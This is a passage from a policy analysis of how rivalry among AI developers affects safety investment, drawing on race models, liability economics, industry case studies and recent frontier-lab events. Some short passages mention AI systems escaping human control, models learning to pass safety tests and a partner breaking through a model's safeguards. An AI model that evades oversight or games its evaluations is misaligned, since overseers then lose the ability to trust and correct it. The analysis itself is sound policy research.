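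A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the accumulated hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The threshold is only r for a common rule that sets one pace for everyone. In Gan's main case, the threshold is 8.3 percent a month for each of three racing laboratories and 0.25 percent a month for the common rule.

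The resulting chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five, compared with 6 percent under the common rule. A lone laboratory would move at the common rule's pace, because the threshold is also r when N = 1. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5, three racing laboratories would put all the rest into research, and the risk would fall only from 75 percent to 54 percent.

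These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that three laboratories race at an assumed speed. The main case also assumes that, at a given pace, the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory brings its own hazard, individual laboratories may slow as others join, but the total risk still rises with each added laboratory, from one to five.

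*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). The fixed pool matters for policy because breaking up a developer divides its chips and staff, while a new entrant may bring its own.

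Rivalry can also make firms wait. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms each choose whether to release a product now or test it privately for one period. A firm that releases alone keeps more than half the market later if its product proves safe. When that advantage is large, both may release too early. But release also reveals whether the technology is dangerous, so each firm has a reason to let its rival release first. If the two technologies are very similar and private tests are poor, one or both firms may hold back even though releasing both products would maximize their joint profit. As the chance of an unsafe product rises, the outcome shifts from premature release to this excessive waiting. Once the risk is high enough, neither firm releases at first, with or without competition.

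*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other and can change their development speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In equilibrium, the firms race if the danger is low, restrain themselves without any agreement if it is high, and may do either in between. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms both favour restraint.

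Secrecy has opposite effects in the two kinds of race. In the 2013 model, knowing a rival's capability is dangerous because each team chooses once and cannot respond later. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Developers update their plans constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to whether a regulator should require developers to disclose internal progress.

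### Author's own example: safety that sells

Suppose buyers spend a fixed total R and divide it among n firms in proportion to the safety each firm has bought. Safety costs c per unit, so a firm that buys x units while its rivals buy Y in total makes a profit of Rx/(x + Y) − cx.

1. One more unit of safety brings in RY/(x + Y)² of extra revenue and costs c.
2. Identical firms buy the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x and x + Y = nx. Setting the extra revenue equal to the cost gives R(n − 1)/(n²x) = c.
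3. Each firm therefore buys x = R(n − 1)/(n²c) units of safety and spends cx = R(n − 1)/n² on them.
4. Together the firms spend R(n − 1)/n.

With R set at 100, the two examples compare as follows:

| Firms | Safety level when safety costs speed | Spending per firm when safety sells | Total spending when safety sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
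| 4 | 0.57 | 18.8 | 75 |

The monopolist collects all the revenue whatever it does, so it spends nothing on safety. Spending per firm is highest with two firms, while total spending keeps rising as more join. A merger from four firms to three would therefore raise spending per firm and lower the total. If each firm's safety work protects only its own product, spending per firm is the better measure. If firms publish their methods for all to use, the total matters more, at least when they aren't duplicating each other's research.

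The monopolist's zero depends on R being fixed. If buyers could refuse an unsafe product altogether, even a monopolist would spend something on safety.

### Whether buyers can see safety

In the traditional theory of product liability, the number of firms does not affect safety. Daughety and Reinganum explain the reasoning in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (2016). Buyers know how much harm to expect from a product and pay less for a dangerous one. A seller that takes care x therefore bears the production cost c(x) and, through the lower price, the expected harm h(x). It makes the most profit by minimising c(x) + h(x), which does not depend on the number of rivals. A monopolist sells less than a competitive industry would, but each unit is just as safe. If buyers cannot see safety and the law imposes no liability, a firm chooses no safety.

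This neutral result requires the cost of safety to rise with each unit sold. Much AI safety work is different, because testing a model for dangerous abilities costs about the same for a thousand users as for a billion. An earlier paper, *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005), lets safety affect fixed costs too. In its model, adding a firm always reduces each firm's safety effort, probably because each firm has fewer sales over which to recover the investment. As the products become more alike, safety effort first falls, then rises because a safer product takes more customers from a close substitute. When the products are close enough substitutes, firms spend more on safety than is best for society, because winning a customer from a rival benefits the firm but not society.

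*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a language-model provider that serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. An agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice loses money and reputation. Competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees don't capture all the value its safety work creates for them. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result supports competition among chatbot businesses as a way to reduce everyday errors, but a frontier regulator can learn little from it about disasters.

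Buyers who can't inspect safety directly may still punish a firm after an accident, which gives firms a reason to invest in safety. Chen and Hua (2017) find that extra competitors weaken this incentive, because a firm gains less by keeping a good reputation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models teams that share the market according to how fast they develop, but a careless team may be found out and lose everything. Suppose carelessness doubles a team's speed. Against one careful rival, it gets two-thirds of the market instead of half. Leaving disasters aside, carelessness is then more profitable if the chance of exposure is below one-quarter, even if precautions cost nothing. Publishing the results of independent tests would raise that chance.

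### Who bears the harm

Visible safety helps only if buyers care about the harm in question. Many potential AI harms fall on third parties, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, so companies may have too little reason to prevent them. A bank will pay more for a model that keeps its data secret, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. Daughety and Reinganum note that consumers can pass their expected losses back to the firm by paying less, but third parties can't.

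The case for concentration is that a large firm has more of its own money at stake. If a disaster would destroy the whole industry's profits, each of N equal firms counts only 1/N of that loss, while a monopolist counts all of it.

Gan separates this effect from the contest for the prize. Of the 8.3 percent threshold for three laboratories, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from counting only part of the hazard and 7.5 from the contest. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If each laboratory instead counted the full hazard from its own research while still racing for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 percent. A monopoly would remove both problems, but most of the benefit would come from ending the contest.

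Complete openness would also remove both problems in Gan's model. If laboratories published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the hazard that its research added, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, so the result does not cover the risk that people would misuse the published findings.

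Even a monopolist counts only the industry's loss, which may be much smaller than society's. Choi and colleagues work out how much a single firm should have to pay if its product proves unsafe. Let its profit from a safe product be 1, the benefit to consumers C and the harm from an unsafe product D. The firm releases its product when society would want it to if its liability for an unsafe one is L = D/(1 + C). For example, if C is 4 and D is 10, the right liability is 2. This is a fifth of the harm because the firm's profit is a fifth of the total benefit from a safe product. With any lower liability, the firm releases too readily, even without rivals. A firm can't pay out more than it owns, so for the worst disasters no liability rule could make L high enough.

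The main reply to the case for concentration is that a monopolist also loses the pressure to improve. Its customers cannot switch to a rival, and they have no other product to compare its safety with. Because concentration weakens market forces in this way, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* recommends that regulators set quality and safety standards for the leading producers, much as they do for public utilities.

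Each argument holds for a different kind of harm. The monopolist's larger stake matters most for a disaster that would ruin the whole industry, while competitive pressure works best on faults that customers notice. Neither protects outsiders from harm that leaves the industry's profits intact, so governments need liability or direct rules to address it, however many firms there are.

### How close the rivals are, and whether the leader has slack

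A firm with a comfortable lead can give up some of it for safety, though it may prefer to use the lead for something else. In the 2013 model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. In the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, an essay on slowing AI, argues informally that one safety-conscious company with a clear lead could move cautiously. The essay also concedes that if one company controlled the whole supply chain, others could do little if that company were careless.

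Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but that the effect on the chance of disaster reverses at the critical market size. UChicago Harris explains that when there are few firms, extra resources may allow them to invest in safety as well as capability. In a crowded market, extra resources can make the race more dangerous. A subsidy or a large cloud investment could therefore help or harm safety, depending on how many developers already exist.

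Close rivalry encourages safety spending when customers value safety. They can easily switch between nearly identical competitors, which rewards the safer firm if they can tell which one it is. In a race, by contrast, a close competitor leaves the leader no time for precautions.

A merger can therefore reduce the number of firms and still make the leader less careful. For example, three developers might have capabilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6, in a race where everyone knows these figures and enmity is 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.3, so its safety level is 0.6. If the two followers merge and together reach 0.9, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the leader's safety falls to 0.2. If the leader instead buys the runner-up and gains no capability from it, the lead grows to 0.4 and the leader's safety rises to 0.8. Both mergers leave two firms, but in this race only the merger that strengthens the dominant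 company improves safety.

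## Checking the models against evidence from AI and other industries

Researchers cannot directly test whether rivalry lowers safety investment, because they cannot rerun the AI industry with fewer developers. They can examine what AI developers have written and done while competing, and studies of older industries in which economists could compare places with many rivals to places with few. The AI evidence is a good guide to developers' motives but a much weaker guide to what competition caused. Competition intensified between 2023 and 2026, but models also became more dangerous and American politics turned against regulation, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate.

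### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety frameworks let them relax safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen frameworks allow this explicitly or implicitly: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

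OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may lower its safeguards only if the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that once people can get a dangerous capability elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model prevent little harm.

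Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can apply such a clause reliably. The company would have to judge a rival's model from outside, including safeguards that the rival may keep secret. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a second lax model adds harm even when the first is already available. Several small reductions, each acceptable alone, can also add up to a large one.

The clauses are good evidence that developers expect pressure from less careful rivals, but they do not prove that this pressure has led any developer to relax a safeguard. Google DeepMind removed its broadest wording in September 2025, though it kept a narrower comparison for security.

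### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

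Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the accompanying announcement. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had become hostile to regulation. Anthropic also said that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Competition was more prominent in press coverage. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In a statement included in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

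Anthropic kept two narrower promises to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will hold back until it matches them. The first promise resembles the race models, in which a comfortable lead lets a developer be more cautious. But when several laboratories are a few months apart, neither promise is likely to apply, because nobody has a clear lead and the second doesn't apply if even one rival is careless. Each additional close rival makes both conditions harder to meet.

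This is direct evidence of motive because it comes from the company that made the decision. But Anthropic had several motives, and it had reason to emphasize competition because it was asking governments to regulate the whole industry. It would have made the same change whether its rivals forced it to or it was using them as an excuse. By its own account, it weakened the promise because it expected rivals to be careless in the future. The change also doesn't show whether Anthropic's safety spending rose or fell.

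Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). That four companies did this suggests a common cause, which could be competition but could also be the change in political mood in Washington.

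### Shorter tests, worried staff and a pause

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, and that one tester called this "reckless". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* offers a more benign explanation, which is that the company now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up. A week of automated testing on a modest update may find as many problems as a month of manual testing. The Financial Times report establishes that the calendar time for testing shrank as rivals caught up, but not that the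 tests became worse or that the rivals were the reason.

Some staff did blame commercial pressure. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, also quotes a safety researcher who left later and warned that when laboratories cut corners to catch up, they push "all to speed up". People who resign in protest are not typical of a company's staff, but they have seen its decisions from inside.

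A much larger group made a similar claim in July 2026 in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. The statement's website lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, slightly fewer than the figure in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026). The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

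These people help set the pace they complain about, so their testimony deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But they also want the whole industry to slow down, and the claim that nobody can slow down alone supports that request. The Associated Press reported that the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit over an alleged slowdown agreement treat the July statement as an early sign of coordination. The mention of countries also matters for competition policy. If part of the pressure comes from China, reducing the number of American developers would not remove that part.

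In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had slowed development on its own. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold afterwards, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company cited the Hugging Face hack and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of development over safety. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that Anthropic also reported slowing its own reinforcement learning.

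The pause shows that competitive pressure does not always keep a developer from slowing down. It fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms hold back without any agreement once the danger is high enough. But it also followed an embarrassing incident and a written policy that requires stronger safeguards at the Critical level, so it is little evidence of what a developer does when a danger is less obvious. And no one can tell whether OpenAI would have stopped for two weeks or for six months if it had no close rivals.

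### Signs that rivalry can raise safety

Williams and colleagues mention a "trust premium", meaning that a company known for safety may attract customers, partners and staff more easily. There is little direct evidence of its size. Anthropic has the top score in the Future of Life Institute's index and, by late 2026, more revenue than OpenAI, but its customers may be choosing Claude because it writes code well. Measuring the premium would require observing buyers choose between models that differ only in safety.

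The evidence that developers imitate each other is clearer. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies promised frameworks at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. It counts twelve companies that had published one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that these frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

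The timing supports Anthropic's idea of a "race to the top", but governments were also pressing developers to act. The Seoul commitments asked for frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first that month. Rivals may also have copied the escape clause. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind added one in February 2025 and OpenAI followed in April. Copying can spread weaker promises as easily as stronger ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence that the shared voluntary measures work in the long term.

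Comparative scores let an outsider follow the same companies over time. The table compares the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. An independent panel gives the grades, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
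| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The average index score fell from 1.56 to 1.39, which is hard to reconcile with a general race to the top. The three leaders' scores hardly changed, and most of the fall came from companies further behind, although Meta, which also trails the leaders, improved its score. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among pairs of participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. An experiment can isolate the effect of falling behind better than an index can, but these participants were not running companies.

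Two editions seven months apart can't establish a trend, and the institute changed some of its indicators between them. The scores also depend partly on what companies disclose. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading developers answered the institute's survey for the first time in the December edition. Being compared with rivals may have encouraged them to answer, but a company can disclose more without becoming safer.

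Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has a longer record but a similar problem. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. In 2025 its compilers changed the indicators and added four companies, all of which scored 32 or less, so part of the fall comes from these changes. IBM scored highest, with 95. That may be because it sells mainly to businesses, which often ask for documentation, but it may also be because IBM isn't racing to build the most capable model.

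### Garages, hospitals and banks

In New York State, most vehicles need regular emissions tests, which private garages carry out for a capped fee. Drivers want to pass, and the pollution from a car that should have failed mostly harms other people. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Competition wasn't assigned at random, so other local differences may explain some of the gap in pass rates. But the lost customers show that competition gives garages a reason to be lenient, since drivers can more easily leave a strict garage when there is another nearby.

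Competition had the opposite effect on English hospitals. In 2006 the National Health Service began to let patients choose where to have planned treatment, at prices set by the government. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared hospitals with many potential rivals to those with few, before and after the reform. A 10 percent lower Herfindahl-Hirschman index was associated with a fall of about 3 percent in deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, and costs did not rise. Heart-attack patients rarely choose their hospital, so the study used their survival to measure its general quality. The before-and-after comparison makes this stronger evidence of cause than the garage study, although it can't rule out every other change that affected the two groups differently.

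An earlier reform of the same health service had a worse result. In the 1990s hospitals competed for contracts partly on price, and nobody published their death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage found in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that hospitals facing more competition cut their waiting times, which buyers could see, but more of their heart-attack patients died.

Evidence on whether competition makes banks take more risk is mixed. Deposit insurance protects ordinary savers if a bank fails, so they have little reason to look for a careful one. The prospect of losing its future profits may still restrain the bank. Suppose a gamble earns an extra 5 with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise ruins the bank, whose future profits are worth V. The gamble pays if 0.8(V + 5) > V, which means V < 20. If new competitors cut V from 30 to 10, a bank that used to refuse the gamble will take it. *Deposit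 Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) tested this idea on large American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, when states were removing barriers to competition. Banks with a high market value relative to their assets, which Keeley took as a sign of market power, held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, so the people with money at risk considered them safer.

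Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, point out that banks also compete to lend. A bank with few rivals charges higher interest, and borrowers who owe more take bigger risks to repay it. More of them then default, so a concentrated banking system can be riskier than a competitive one. That paper is purely theoretical, but a follow-up by Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal (2006), *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, tested the idea on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and on banks in 134 non-industrialised countries from 1993 to 2004. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure. The two lines of work use different measures of market power and of risk, and neither can rule out that weak banks changed the market rather than the reverse.

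### Whether customers want safety and can see it

| Setting | Does the customer want safety? | Can the customer see it? | Effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Mostly not; drivers want to pass | They see the result | More lenient tests |
| Hospitals after 2006 | Yes | Partly | Fewer deaths |
| Hospitals in the 1990s | Yes | Waiting times, but not death rates | Shorter waits, more deaths |
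| Banks | Insured savers have little reason to | Hardly | Studies disagree |

Regulators limited prices for both the garages and the hospitals after 2006, so price rules alone can't explain the opposite results. The difference in what customers wanted can explain them. Patients wanted good care and had some way to find it, while drivers wanted inspectors to overlook problems. Insured depositors put little pressure on banks, and the outcome there depends on less direct effects that economists still dispute.

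AI developers face all of these situations at once. A company that buys a model for its accounts department wants few errors and tight data security, and it can test for errors before signing, so competition should help. It can't easily check whether the developer's research systems are secure, so that kind of safety is more like the death rates of the 1990s. A user annoyed by a refusal is in the driver's position when the refused request could hurt someone else. The closest parallels for catastrophic risks are therefore the cases in which competition did harm, though none of these industries risked a disaster that would ruin every firm in it.

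The garages also illustrate a risk of independent testing. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, the evaluators will compete for their business, and a strict one may lose it. Anthropic says its outside reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and success. A regulator could go further and assign the evaluators itself. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with this approach among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. When the auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to checks, they reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

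### What a regulator should measure

A regulator needs several years of comparable figures on safety effort from every developer. It could then see whether that effort falls after a rival's release, a merger or a new firm's entry, and whether it falls more at the developers most exposed to the change.

Testing time is the easiest to define. The regulator could record the dates when testers receive a model, when the company first puts it to ordinary internal use and when it is released to the public, then count the days between them. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a way to make the starting date verifiable. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model, with an auditor. For a minimum period after that, beginning at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90, the developer could use the model only for safety testing.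 Filing the hash would be useful even without a compulsory wait. The regulator would also need to know what the tests covered, because automated tests can fit more into each day.

Computing power is harder to compare. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors, meaning compute used to run models. If the monitored work took 30 percent of the company's total compute, for example, monitoring would take another 6 percent of the total. Safety research would add to that, but some of it also improves the product, so developers could classify the same work differently. The regulator should define what counts as safety work and ask for its share of all compute, which is the quantity in Gan's model.

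A useful record of a delay would give its length, the reason for it, the work affected and the safeguard that allowed the work to resume. It should also note any use of a clause about competitors, with the evidence that the rival was less careful. OpenAI disclosed the length of its pause and the run still on hold, but not how much the pause cost.

Developers publish some of this, though rarely in comparable form. In its framework, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of testing for major releases, but not how long the tests took. Anthropic's February policy requires a risk report every three to six months. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its rivals' if the company judges the industry's risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by the risks its rivals pose. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to report how many days testing took or what share of compute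 was used for safety, and the company may redact the public version of the report.

These figures on time and compute measure effort, which can be wasted. Cotra points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that training may just teach models to do well on the available tests. A developer could spend 90 days on a test that its model has learned to pass. The regulator therefore also needs incident reports and repeat tests by outsiders.

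## Testing the claim that fewer developers are easier to oversee

A regulator that wants comparable figures and repeat tests from every developer needs skilled staff and access to each laboratory. This is the practical argument for having few developers, and it would hold even if competition had no effect on safety spending.

### The case for small numbers

When there are fewer developers, inspectors have fewer sites to visit, and the few people who can test frontier models well can spend more time on each developer. Thieves have fewer places from which to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A government seeking voluntary commitments from the industry also has fewer companies to persuade. If each developer has an independent 90 percent chance of signing an agreement, all of them will sign 73 percent of the time when there are three developers, but only 35 percent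 of the time when there are ten. A law removes this last advantage because it binds developers whether or not they agree to it.

*Horizontal and Vertical Integration* describes a hypothetical supply chain with a single company at each of five levels: chips, operating systems, training data, base models and fine-tuning. Any one company could slow the others down, because they could not turn to a competitor of that company. This is an argument for having few firms at each level, but against having one firm span several levels, as Google does.

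Having fewer developers to oversee would save fewer inspectors than it might seem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent the late summer and autumn of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or 27.5 staff-weeks. If a regulator did a study of that size at every developer four times a year, it would need 330 staff-weeks a year for three developers and 1,100 for ten, or about 7 and 24 people working 46 weeks a year.

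A full inspection would cover many more questions. If it took ten times the work, inspecting ten developers instead of three would require about 170 more people. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions Anthropic advertisements offering entry-level staff around $400,000. At that salary, the extra inspectors would cost some $67 million a year, less than a thousandth of Anthropic's annualized revenue. Finding 170 people who can do the job would be harder than paying them, so the scarcity of evaluators supports the claim better than cost does.

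### Author's own example: three developers or ten

Suppose each developer independently has a 2 percent chance of a serious failure each year. The chance that at least one of n developers fails in a year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 5.9 percent for three developers and 18.3 percent for ten. Whether this difference matters depends on how the harm grows. The table shows the expected yearly harm for equal-sized developers, on a scale where 100 is the worst possible outcome.

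| How harm grows | One developer | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share of users affected | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A failure anywhere causes the worst outcome | 2.0 | 5.9 | 18.3 |
| With the square of the share of users affected | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In the first row, ten developers fail more often than three, but each failure reaches fewer people, and the two effects cancel. The second row applies to a stolen model that helps someone build a weapon, or an AI system that escapes human control. The third applies to a service outage. If a tenth of banks and hospitals lose access to their model, they can borrow capacity from the rest, but not if they all depend on the same model. The chance that they all lose access at once is 2 percent a year with a single developer and 8 in a million with three independent developers.

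Real failures are not fully independent. Developers rent computing from the same cloud providers and train their models in similar ways, and an evaluator who works for all of them may miss the same flaw at every one. If failures always happened together, the chance of at least one would be 2 percent however many developers there were.

The example also assumes that each developer stays as careful when there are fewer of them. If any single failure would be catastrophic, three developers are safer than ten until each one's yearly risk of failure passes 6.5 percent. If the harm from a failure is proportional to the developer's market share, three developers are worse than ten once each one's yearly risk rises above 2 percent. The argument for having few developers therefore applies mainly to catastrophic failures.

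### What METR found at Anthropic, and what it could publish

METR's study of Anthropic was the kind of deep inspection that having few developers is supposed to allow. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gave it "unprecedented access". The access covered training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

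METR has also found weaknesses in Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

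Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the November estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that the cuts had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Most confidential audits allow less disclosure, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. Cotra, who works at METR, had warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgement.

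Parliament did not get the full text either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and science committee, asked Anthropic for it in late November, and Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter on 4 December. In the letter, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that the refusal reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition with their peers above public safety.

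The stated reason for the secrecy gives some support to the case for few developers, because a company without rivals would have less to lose from publication. But rivalry doesn't explain why a committee can't read the evidence in private. Bank supervisors routinely read confidential accounts because the law entitles them to. METR saw the data because Anthropic agreed to show it, and Anthropic can also refuse. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Having fewer developers would not have given the institute any right to demand the model.

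### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the benchmarks used to decide which models count may never become public because they will be classified.

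Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two new models. These were Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Mythos 5, the stronger cybersecurity model behind it. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

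The two sides disagreed about the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said a trusted partner had broken through Fable's safeguards in a way that could help make a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find too. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict those other models.

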